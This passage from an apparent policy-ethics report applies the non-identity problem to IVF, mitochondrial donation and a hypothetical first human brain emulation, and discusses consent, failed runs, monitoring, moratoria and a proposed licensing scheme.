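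Scott and Wilkinson report that UK policy documents presented mitochondrial donation as treatment of a future person, while the US expert committee held that only the prospective parents could be said to receive treatment. Treatment is also a legal category in the UK, where the HFEA can license only research, treatment and storage.

Anyone who thinks that Zhang saved this boy must suppose that the boy would otherwise have existed and been ill. By the same reasoning, a child whom the procedure damaged could say that he would otherwise have existed undamaged. A doctor who takes credit for saving one child therefore cannot consistently use the non-identity problem to escape blame for damaging another.

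### Start now, or wait five years

A regulator's choice shows how the main answers to the non-identity problem differ. Suppose a clinic could offer a new method of conception now, and 100 children would be born, 20 of them with severe impairments caused by the method. If the clinic instead waited five years for more laboratory research, 100 different children would be born, 5 of them with severe impairments. Every child would have a life worth living.

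If an unimpaired life scores 80 and a severely impaired life scores 40, on an invented scale where zero is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it, starting now gives a total of (80 × 80) + (20 × 40) = 7,200, an average of 72 per child. Waiting gives (95 × 80) + (5 × 40) = 7,800, an average of 78.

The philosopher David Boonin accepts the conclusion, which most people resist, that starting now does not wrong the 20 impaired children, because none of them could have existed without the impairment. He thinks people feel otherwise out of habit. Someone with a hard life has usually been made worse off by somebody, and people expect the same in the rare case where it isn't true. According to the encyclopedia, however, many philosophers clearly distinguish having a hard life from having been made worse off and still think the act wrong.

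Boonin's argument covers only lives worth living, but David Heyd goes further. He thinks that comparing a life with never existing makes no sense, and concludes that creating someone does not wrong them, even if their life is dreadful.

Under this answer, the method can still be wrong because it can hurt people other than the child. Alonso and Savulescu mention the parents, whose lives may become harder, and other researchers, whose work may suffer from a public backlash. But if nobody else objected, this answer would allow a scientist to design an embryo to become blind, deaf and mentally impaired, as long as the embryo would not otherwise exist. Alonso and Savulescu find this "too much to swallow".

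Parfit's Principle Q applies when the same number of people would live either way. It holds that the outcome in which people are worse off is the worse outcome, even if it is worse for nobody in particular. In the example, the 20 impaired children still have no complaint, but under Q the regulator has a reason to wait, because only 5 children in the later group would be impaired.

Lillehammer, in *Benefit, Disability and the Non-Identity Problem*, objects that parents do not choose children in this impartial way and are not obliged to. A painter who gives a friend a competent imitation of Canaletto has done nothing wrong by not painting a better picture in his own style. The objection has some force for a couple, who have personal reasons for wanting a child now, but much less for a regulator, who has no personal tie to either group of children. Lillehammer agrees that policies for whole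 populations call for a more impartial view.

In a related proposal, *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem*, Räsänen (2023) argues that parents who choose a blind embryo when they could choose a sighted one harm "their child", whoever that child turns out to be. For example, a couple might lower the chance that "their child" is severely impaired from 20 per cent to 5 per cent by waiting five years to conceive. Parfit had considered this approach and doubted that it explains the wrong, because "their child" would be a different person depending on the choice, and neither person is made worse off.

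**Existence as a benefit.** In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) argued that giving someone a life worth living benefits that person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. On this view Zhang benefited the boy, though he did not save him. Under Parfit's "Wide Dual Principle", one outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. If the second part is read as an average, waiting is better in both ways, with a total of 7,800 against 7,200 and an average of 78 against 72. According to the principle, the problem with starting now is that the children who would be born later would gain more from existing than the children born now.

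**Harm without comparison.** Seana Shiffrin gives the example of a person hit on the head by a gold bar that someone dropped from the sky as a gift. The gold may more than make up for the injury, but the blow still harmed them. Shiffrin thinks people may harm someone without consent to prevent something worse, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient, but not merely to benefit them. Leon Kass similarly objected in 1971 that nobody had the authority to choose hazards for a child who had no illness to treat. Elizabeth Harman counts states such as pain, disease, deformity and early death as harms in themselves.

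In the example, this answer implies that starting now harms 20 children and waiting harms 5, so there is a strong reason to wait. It takes the impaired child's suffering seriously without claiming that it would have been better for the child never to exist. But every child will suffer pain and illness at some time, so it also implies that all parents harm their children by having them. Defenders can say that the joys of life usually outweigh such harms. Alonso and Savulescu point out that once benefits can outweigh harms, the conclusion depends on how much more harms count than benefits, and nobody has a precise figure. If harms count double, a life worth living could still easily justify most of the impairments in the example.

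James Woodward argues that a person can be wronged without being made worse off. In his example, an airline agent refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saves the man's life but still violates his rights. Similarly, David Velleman holds that a child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances, and does not give up that right by being glad to be alive.

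Parfit thought that a person who does not regret existing may in effect waive the right, much as an unconscious patient would accept surgery. Boonin gives a case in which a broken promise seems worth accepting. You will die without my kidney, and I will either promise to give you the kidney and paint your house, then break the second promise, or promise nothing and give nothing. Nobody would blame me for making both promises. But the case is less persuasive when the violated right protects someone from slavery or constant pain, because an unpainted house is a small loss.

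Whether the children in the example were wronged depends on what they had a right to. Starting now would violate a right to be born without severe impairment 20 times, and waiting would violate it 5 times. Taken strictly, that right would forbid the procedure even after the wait, and would forbid many couples to conceive. A duty to take reasonable care before creating someone is easier to defend. It would require the researchers to do the laboratory work that could reveal the danger, and the regulator to reject a method whose known risk was too high. The welfare duty on UK clinics can be read in the same way. If the researchers neglected the duty of reasonable care, they wronged all 100 children, not only the 20 who happened to be born impaired.

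### When waiting means fewer births

Many of Newcastle's patients were in their mid-thirties, and some who waited five years would get no usable embryos. Suppose that only 60 children would be born after the wait, 3 of them with severe impairments. The average score is still 78, but the total falls to (57 × 80) + (3 × 40) = 4,680.

Principle Q cannot decide this case, because it applies only when the same number of people would exist either way. A theory that adds up well-being favours starting now, which gives a total of 7,200, over waiting, which gives 4,680. With the same 5 per cent rate of impairment, it would favour waiting only if at least 93 children were born after the wait. But it implies the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. A theory that averages well-being favours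 waiting, and would even if only ten children were born after the wait. But it counts the birth of a very happy child as a loss if everyone else is happier still.

A compromise called critical-level utilitarianism counts a life as an improvement only if it scores above some level higher than zero. If the level is 30, starting now scores 100 × (72 − 30) = 4,200, and waiting scores 60 × (78 − 30) = 2,880. The regulator should still start, but the number of later births needed to justify waiting falls from 93 to 88. The compromise also has an unwelcome result, since it can rank a population of mildly good lives below one in which every life is bad.

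| Answer | 100 births after the wait | 60 births after the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is wronged | The impaired children give no reason to wait | The same, and couples who lose their chance are a reason to start |
| Principle Q | Wait | No verdict |
| Highest total | Wait | Start now |
| Highest average | Wait | Wait |
| Existence as a benefit (Parfit's dual principle) | Wait | Better in total to start, better per person to wait |
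| Harm without comparison | Wait: 5 harmed instead of 20 | Wait: 3 harmed instead of 20 |
| Right to be born without severe impairment | Wait, though 5 violations remain | Wait, though 3 violations remain |

When the same number of people would exist either way, every answer except the first favours waiting. When the numbers differ, as they do in almost all real decisions, the answers diverge, and Parfit's dual principle does not settle the choice because he did not specify how to weigh its two parts.

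Waiting would harm the couples who wanted the 40 children who would never be born. The children themselves have no complaint, since they never exist. A regulator can weigh the couples' loss against the burden on 17 more people with severe impairments without first deciding how many people there should be. The loss is smaller for a couple who would accept a donor's egg. The figures hold only if laboratory work can lower the risk. If researchers could learn only from the first children, waiting would pass the same risk to a later group.

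If a clinic fertilised the couples' eggs now and froze them until the safer method was ready, the same 100 children could be born in five years, each with a 5 per cent risk instead of 20. Using the unsafe method on those fertilised eggs today would be worse for particular children, and even Boonin would have to count it as a harm to them. Freezing unfertilised eggs would not have this effect, because a different sperm would probably fertilise each egg later, but it would let more of the couples wait.

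### Acts after the child exists

The non-identity problem concerns only acts that a person's existence depends on. In Gregory Kavka's best-known case, a couple sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave for $50,000. They would not have had this child without the contract, so perhaps signing it did not make the child worse off. Handing the child over did, because the couple could have broken the contract and kept the child free.

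The parents might answer that they would never have conceived the child if they had not planned to hand it over. This is the package argument again, and it fails for the same reason. A plan made before conception does not remove the parents' choice once the child exists.

Clinics are in the same position. If pronuclear transfer contributed to the heart condition of one of the Newcastle babies, philosophers could argue about whether creating her with that risk wronged her. But if her doctors had seen the heart scan and failed to treat her, they would clearly have wronged her, because the same girl would have been healthier with the medicines. She would have the same claim to proper care even if the procedure had not contributed to her condition.

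Ending follow-up early can do similar damage. Suppose a clinic planned check-ups into adulthood but stopped them when the child was seven, and a harmful variant then increased unnoticed. If early treatment would have helped, the child is worse off because the checks stopped. If no treatment exists, a girl may still lose the warning she needs before having children. Parents who hide how a child was conceived can cause the same loss, although they may be protecting the child from distress.

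The clinic cannot defend itself by pointing out that it gave the child life. Parents also give their children life, and nobody thinks this entitles them to withhold food or medicine.

Sometimes the failure does lead back to the decision to create the child. A small company may offer the method without money for long-term checks, knowing that it could not afford to treat anyone if it had to pay for the checks. When they are due, it cannot carry them out, so its fault lies in having started without the funds. But it can point out that this child would not exist if it had waited to raise them. A regulator can avoid this difficulty by requiring the company to set the money aside before the first conception, so that it can pay for the checks it has a duty to carry out.

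Compensation rules also need to separate harm caused by the method from harm caused by later neglect. According to the encyclopedia, most courts have rejected "wrongful life" claims, in which a child sues professionals whose negligence led to its birth with a serious inherited disorder, because the judges could not see how the child was worse off. A child whose illness a clinic later ignored can bring an ordinary negligence claim. To cover damage from the method itself, a licence could require the clinic to pay for the child's care whatever the cause of the illness, so the family would not have to prove that the child was worse off than if it had never existed.

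## A first human brain emulation as the next case

No animal has a validated emulation of its whole brain. Researchers have mapped the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, some ten times, but according to Carboncopies, a brain emulation foundation, nobody has a validated working model even of a brain that small. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) announced the largest complete map, a wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's central nervous system with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Six months earlier, the San Francisco company Eon Systems had linked a simplified model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked to food, cleaned its antennae and ate. According to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the model largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones, and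 only a few of the fly's output neurons steer the body. In November 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and its Japanese partners simulated a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, but they built it from databases of cell types and connections, not from a scan of one mouse. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre. The largest mapped piece of human brain is about the same size, which is less than a millionth of the whole.

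Forecasts for the first human brain emulation differ. The Decoder reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and a human brain in the long term. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, expects fly or fish emulations within years, but mouse and human emulations only after enormous investment. In November 2026, Stanford scientists announced a plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) mentions doubts about whether it would be useful or feasible. Such a twin might match a brain's recorded activity without reproducing what causes it, in which case it would not be an emulation.

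Critics also questioned what Eon's fly proved. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained a separate network to translate between them until the fly walked. Walking is therefore poor evidence that a model has reproduced a fly's brain. Philip Shiu of Eon partly agreed, telling The Transmitter that the company's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). The same doubt would apply to a human emulation that seemed to talk normally.

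### Whose consent it would be

Mapping a brain's wiring in full detail destroys the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image them. The source person would therefore almost certainly be dead before the emulation first ran. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for emulation, compares destructive scanning to assisted suicide.

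Suppose Ana, who is dying, agrees to let a laboratory scan her brain after her death and run an emulation of it. She reads about the risks and signs a form.

If Ana survives as the emulation, she is the subject and has consented. Her consent form works like the instructions that patients write in case they lose the capacity to decide. Like any research subject, she could withdraw her consent and leave the study at any time.

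If the emulation is a new person, it remembers giving consent that someone else gave. It may recall the room, the form and the wish to help science. It is then in much the same position as the future child in IVF, but its memory may also persuade it that it has no right to complain. Staff who showed it the signature would reinforce this mistake.

Carboncopies links emulation to the idea, drawn partly from Parfit, that a person's psychology can continue in a new form. But psychological continuity comes in degrees. An emulation that remembered Ana's life and reasoned as she did might continue her, while one that could not recognise her name or finish a thought hardly would. If so, inherited consent is weakest in the runs that go wrong, where the subject is most likely to suffer. Carboncopies does not make this argument, but it seems to follow from the idea of continuity. A defender of inherited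 consent could point out that people sometimes agree in advance to take part in dementia research, although little of their psychology may remain by then. That consent is convincing partly because the person has the same living body before and after the dementia develops, and an emulation has no such connection to Ana.

Copies make the difficulty worse. If the laboratory started two emulations from one scan, both would remember signing, but they would soon have different experiences, so they could not both be the woman who signed.

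Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company called OpenMind that scans the brains of thousands of volunteers and starts an emulation, Emma, from averages of the scans. Every volunteer agreed to be scanned, but none of them is Emma. The company might train her to agree to her treatment, but Bradley and Saad object that the training would have to begin before she could consent to it. She could not give informed consent while the company was deceiving her about her situation, and her mind would change so much that agreeing at one point would not guarantee she would agree later.

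The emulation may also have no experiences, in which case nobody is at risk. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has suggested that consciousness might depend on the physical workings of real neurons, which a model at the level of whole neurons would leave out. According to Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), Sandberg accepts that nobody can settle such questions beforehand and describes emulation as a programme for testing them. Researchers would then face the problem Kass raised about IVF, that only a first attempt can show whether there is a danger.

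Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50 per cent or more, and unreasonable to put the chance that her interests match an ordinary human's below 1 per cent. These figures are judgements that nobody can check by measurement. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. Extending it to human emulations is an inference, but the extended principle would require a first run to pass the same scrutiny as an experiment on a living person.

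### Settings before the run and changes during it

A wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not the exact strength or delay of each, so researchers have to fill in the rest (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). The 2024 fly model that Eon built on gave every neuron the same properties and multiplied every connection by one number, which the researchers found by trial and error. If researchers tuned a human brain emulation this way, each trial might create a subject.

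If the emulation is a continuation of Ana, the choice of settings does not raise the non-identity problem, because she existed before the experiment and careless settings would leave her worse off than careful ones.

If the emulation is someone new rather than Ana, whether poor settings harm it depends on what makes it that particular individual. If the scan does, any run from Ana's scan would produce the same new individual, and poor settings would harm someone who could have had better ones. If the exact starting state does, different settings would produce a different individual, and a damaged emulation with a life worth living could not say that better settings would have helped it. Neither answer is entirely convincing, because changing a single connection would surely not create a different person, but changing a third of them might.

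This resembles the dispute about eggs and sperm, except that a laboratory can reuse a scan and, unlike a patient's eggs, the scan does not age. The laboratory can usually improve its model before running the scan, so hurrying is harder to defend than it was for IVF or mitochondrial donation. Someone who hoped to survive as an emulation would also lose little by waiting, provided that the laboratory kept the scan safe.

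Once the run starts, the subject exists. If staff weaken some of its connections in the third hour and cause it pain, they harm an individual who would otherwise have felt none. Planning the change before the run does not excuse the harm, just as planning the sale before conception does not excuse the couple in Kavka's case who conceive a child to sell.

This distinction bears on the defence that Bradley and Saad have OpenMind give. The company says that Emma's life is good for her on balance and that the realistic alternative was not to create her. Bradley and Saad reply with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example that supporting a colleague's pay rise does not entitle him to punch her in the nose. The reply works for anything done to Emma after she exists, but not for the decision to create her, because the colleague would have existed anyway.

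In a separate argument about creation, Bradley and Saad contrast parents, who usually want to love a child and make it happy, with OpenMind, which wants a useful product and can foresee that making it will involve great harm. A research laboratory would fall between the two. Its staff might care about the emulation, as the Newcastle team cares about its patients' children, but they would start the first run mainly to find out whether it works.

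OpenMind's engineers make large changes to Emma, a running emulation. They erase memories, adjust her connections and delete whole copies, and Bradley and Saad conclude that this process creates and destroys many distinct persons. If they are right, a small change resembles a medical treatment, which the emulation could accept or refuse, while a sweeping change may end one subject and start another. Nobody knows where the line falls, and a laboratory would have a strong incentive to describe every change as small.

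### Fifty runs and one success

The Oldham team attempted 56 embryo transfers for every IVF birth. Each failure was a serious loss for the woman. But even if an embryo is a person, it could not suffer, because it had only a few cells and no nervous system. A failed emulation could be a damaged model of an adult brain, with everything needed to feel pain. According to Live Science, Sandberg expects flawed early scans to produce brain-damaged emulations and thinks people would have a duty to look after them.

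A hypothetical programme needs 50 runs to produce one success. The figure is invented, and the example rests on the assumption that a good enough model of a brain has experiences.

| Result of the run | Runs | Chance that the run has a subject | Expected subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity dies out almost at once | 20 | 1% | 0.2 |
| Uncontrolled activity like a seizure | 12 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Disjointed activity like dreaming or psychosis | 10 | 50% | 5 |
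| Coherent but damaged mind | 7 | 100% | 7 |
| Works as intended | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The 49 failures would involve about 13 subjects if emulations can have experiences, and none if they cannot. Someone who thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that they can should expect half as many on average, but would still face an even chance of about 13. Even at Bradley and Saad's lower limit of 1 per cent, the laboratory would be taking a one-in-a-hundred chance of making about 13 people suffer.

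The non-identity argument is a weaker defense for the laboratory than it was for clinics, because a failed emulation may not have a life worth living. It might experience only a minute of terror. The argument could still apply if the failed emulation experienced something like a pleasant dream.

One successful emulation cannot make up for the failed ones. As Bradley and Saad put it, a generous gift to a stranger does not repair stealing from someone else. A utilitarian who adds up everybody's well-being would disagree, and might approve of the programme if the failures were brief and the success lived happily for decades. But the researchers would also be using each failure to improve the next attempt. Edwards learned from his failures too, but the women who went through them had agreed to take part. Carboncopies itself lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical problems of choosing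 between models.

The amount of suffering would depend on how long each run lasted for its subject. Bradley and Saad mention a supercomputer model of a human-sized cerebellum, the part at the back of the brain that coordinates movement, which ran 600 times more slowly than a real one. At that speed, twelve hours of computing would give the subject 72 seconds of experience, so slow computers might protect the first subjects. Fast computers would put them at greater risk of prolonged suffering. In one stage of the story, Emma lives through about ten million years in just under two years of real time.

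A laboratory could reduce failures by emulating animals first, as Sandberg expects scientists to do. Animal work would expose errors in scanning and software, but it could not test language or a sense of identity, and it could itself cause suffering. OpenMind emulated flies, mice and monkeys before starting Emma, and still needed a long period of trial and error. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg also points out that accurate virtual animals might one day replace laboratory animals, but developing them will probably require experiments on real ones first.

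In a 2024 study cited by Bradley and Saad, researchers simulated the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease and remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike interventions on living people, face no restrictions. This is reasonable for a crude model, but it would be dangerous if researchers still assumed it once models became detailed.

### Metzinger's moratorium

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He wanted scientists and philosophers to refine the ban as they learned more. Chomanski traces such arguments to three fears: that engineers may cause suffering by mistake, that nobody may be able to tell when a system becomes conscious or what it feels, and that researchers cannot stop suffering they do not know about.

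The argument is close to the one Kass and Ramsey made against IVF. Healthy IVF children may make their fears look exaggerated, but the record of IVF is weak evidence against a moratorium on emulation. Doctors could see that Louise Brown was healthy, whereas a damaged emulation without a working connection to a voice or body might suffer without anybody noticing, and a laboratory could then delete it as a failed model. The public would read about the successful run without learning of the failures, which would be recorded in a log file.

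A second, stronger objection is that Metzinger's wording might cover useful work on insects and small pieces of tissue, because someone who assigned them any chance of consciousness would be knowingly taking the risk. Mineault is confident that the present fly models are not conscious, but there is no agreed way to prove it. The end date also doesn't depend on what anyone will know by then.

Bradley and Saad suggest a moratorium that would last until there is an adequate plan for both safety and ethical treatment, although they call the option "fleeting and perhaps unrealistic". Their moratorium would cover advanced AI systems as well as emulations, and much of their pessimism comes from the demand for AI. A ban on whole human brain emulations alone would be much easier to adopt now, because nobody can make them or profit from them. Bradley and Saad similarly argue that people can assess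 the interests of emulations more fairly while they have nothing to gain from ignoring those interests. They also warn that automated research could shorten the time available.

The main losers from such a ban would be people who hope to survive as emulations and patients who might one day benefit from experiments on a model brain. Some patients could die waiting. But scans could be stored in the meantime, and researchers could still model circuits too small to have a mind. On balance, a narrow ban that a legislature could lift in stages seems easier to justify than Metzinger's broad ban or no ban at all.

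### Watching over a running emulation

IVF researchers waited decades to examine some effects on the children. An emulation could give its researchers far more information much sooner. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded every neuron in any living animal's brain, but researchers could record every simulated neuron in an emulation without touching it.

Researchers would still have to interpret the recordings. If the emulation closely resembles a healthy brain, the activity that accompanies pain in people may also indicate pain in it. But a damaged emulation may enter states that no human brain has been in. Bradley and Saad think monitoring would be uncertain at best in such states, and they add that a company has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself. They also consider building the emulation without the means to feel pain, but doubt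 that engineers could do this without damaging other abilities.

Complete recording would also remove the emulation's privacy, exposing what it thought of the staff and perhaps what Ana knew about her husband, who never agreed to take part. Bradley and Saad count constant monitoring among the ten ways in which OpenMind wrongs Emma. Several of the others, such as exploiting and brainwashing her, come from OpenMind's wish to sell an obedient worker, and a research laboratory could avoid them. It would be harder for the laboratory to avoid watching and confining an emulation that exists only on its computers. One compromise, which is this report's inference, would be to have software watch for a few signs of distress and alert staff, while the full recordings stay sealed unless the emulation agrees or an emergency requires them.

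Staff could also ask the emulation how it felt, which no one can do with a newborn. The answers would not be fully reliable. A damaged emulation might be unable to speak, or might speak fluently without understanding. If staff had adjusted its settings until it sounded cheerful, its tone would no longer be evidence of how it felt. If a trained network translated the emulation's activity into speech, as Brunton's network turned a worm's activity into walking, a calm answer might come from the network rather than the emulation. A statement that all is well should therefore count for less than a statement that something is wrong. A laboratory that acted on every complaint would sometimes stop a run needlessly, but that is a much smaller error than ignoring a real complaint.

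If experience depends on the computer continuing to run the model, a paused emulation feels nothing, so pausing is the safest first response to distress. But an emulation paused for ten years would lose its friendships, its knowledge of the world would be out of date, and a permanent pause is hard to tell apart from death. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has asked when people may switch off an emulation whose existence is not worth experiencing, or one that cannot express its wishes, and whether they should store it instead. He has also raised the idea of a right to run in real time, since an emulation that thought a hundred times slower than people could not hold a conversation with them.

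Suppose the laboratory saves Ana's emulation after five hours, and at hour ten it begins to suffer. Staff could restore the saved state and try again. The suffering would still have happened, but the restored emulation would not remember it. Either the restored emulation is the same subject, who has lost five hours of memory, or it is a different one, and the subject who suffered no longer exists. Bradley and Saad say that backups at best reduce wrongful destruction while increasing wrongful creation.

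They do not mention a further danger. If the emulation asked at hour eight for the experiment to stop, the laboratory could restore it to a point before it had asked, and keep doing so until it gave a different answer. To prevent this, a refusal would have to bind the laboratory for every later run from the same scan, unless an independent person found good reason to ask again.

**Paying for care.** Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale brain model would need about 10 exaflops, or ten billion billion calculations a second, and between one and three petabytes of memory. The required speed is roughly 25 times that of Fugaku, the Japanese supercomputer that ran the mouse cortex. Keeping the seven damaged but coherent emulations in the example running at full speed would take about 175 such machines. Computers will improve, but the first emulations will be the most expensive to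 run.

Storing an emulation costs far less than running it, so a laboratory short of money would be tempted to store its failures indefinitely and call this care. It should therefore limit its runs to the number of damaged emulations it could afford to support, even if success would take more attempts. This follows from Sandberg's duty of care, though he does not state it as a limit. Some damaged emulations might prefer to stop, and a laboratory with money set aside for their support could honour that wish without being suspected of doing so to save money.

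### A licence for emulation

A licence for emulation could be layered like the UK licence for mitochondrial donation. The arrangement below is an inference, though parts of it come from the proposals already described.

| Layer | Rule | Who decides | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ban | Nobody may run a model of a whole human brain, or of most of one | Legislature | Metzinger and the UK ban on altered embryos |
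| Scan | The source person agrees to named uses, and the regulator controls access to the data | Regulator | Inference |
| Model | The method has passed demanding tests in animals | Expert panel | Zanichelli and colleagues want such tests; making them compulsory is an inference |
| Each run | The laboratory applies for one run, at no more than real-time speed, with money set aside for care | Approvals committee | Inference from the approval of individual patients |
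| Copies | Only one emulation at a time may run from a scan, and restoring a saved state needs approval as a new run | Approvals committee | Sandberg warns of illicit copying; the rule is an inference |
| Guardian | A guardian independent of the laboratory may pause a run at any time | Public body or court | Bradley and Saad discuss a welfare officer; the power to pause is an inference |
| Stopping | The programme halts after five failed runs until a new review | Regulator | Inference |

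An emergency exception would let staff restore a saved state when the guardian agreed that waiting would cause more suffering.

The stopping rule is meant to make the laboratory raise its odds of success on each run, mostly by improving the scan and the animal work. If each run had a one-in-fifty chance, the chance of a success within five runs would be only about 10 per cent. To have an even chance, the laboratory would need to raise the odds for each run to about 13 per cent. If it could not do so without running human models, the rule would in effect continue the ban.

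The definition of a run would be the first place to look for a loophole. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as a whole brain if it includes at least 95 per cent of the neurons, across 95 per cent of the brain's volume. A licensing rule that used this definition would not cover a model with 90 per cent of the neurons, which might be just as able to suffer. It might also not cover a digital twin trained on recordings, and it would not cover Emma if it required a single source person. The law should set a low threshold based on the size and detail of the running model and name the exceptions, as the UK did with techniques for altering embryos.

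Existing US research regulations might not protect Ana's emulation, because they cover only living individuals. Ana would be dead, and officials could decide that her emulation was not a living individual either. A laboratory might then need an ethics committee's approval to interview her husband but not to run the emulation. Bradley and Saad recommend legal protection for systems that deserve moral consideration, and a guardian would need protection of that kind to go to court on an emulation's behalf.

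The guardian might fail even with full legal powers. A person cannot follow a mind that lives through a year in an afternoon, so the licence limits the emulation's speed. A guardian who needed the laboratory's engineers to interpret the recordings would tend to accept their interpretation. Bradley and Saad accept that a welfare officer may be necessary but doubt that one within the company could protect Emma in the wider society, where others would use her. This objection is stronger for a product on sale than for a single emulation in a laboratory.

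Chomanski raises a more basic objection to any single regulator. An emulation depends on whoever controls its computer, and Chomanski asks whether it is acceptable to create anybody so vulnerable. In a thought experiment, a genie offers to bring a frozen embryo to life, with a good chance of a decent life, but only if Balthasar also receives a device that can alter the person's mind or kill them. Chomanski thinks that Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world is perfectly just, that he must refuse if everyone is cruel, and that in the real world the answer depends on what restrains Balthasar. Chomanski concludes that several competing institutions would protect emulations better than one central authority.

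Competition could help an emulation that was able to choose its own guardian or move to another host, but not one that could not yet speak. If laboratories chose the guardians, they would pick those who gave them the least trouble. A sensible system might give one public authority the power to permit a first run, and let the emulation choose among independent guardians as soon as it could understand the choice.

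The licence would be hardest to enforce once the scan left the laboratory. The new map of the fly's nervous system was public, and within two weeks people were connecting it to video games, a robot and a cryptocurrency account. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that software engineers made it run the shooting game *Doom*. Mineault found that in most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine, the brain was not really playing, because much of the performance came from training outside the wiring. But the episode shows how quickly strangers will run a brain map if they can get it. Someone with a copy of Ana's scan and a working model would need only a computer, whereas a foreign IVF clinic needs patients, donors and embryologists.

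At first, the size of that computer would protect her. Running the model a thousand times more slowly would cut the required speed to ten petaflops, which many institutions could supply, but the memory requirement would stay the same. A regulator could therefore require the few operators of large enough machines to check for a licence, though this would stop working as memory became cheaper. The regulator could also require laboratories to keep human scans off public servers, because no authority could recall a scan once copies were in circulation. This would conflict with the open sharing that made the fly map so useful, and would make it harder for other scientists to check a claimed success, but they could check it on the laboratory's own machines, under the guardian's supervision.
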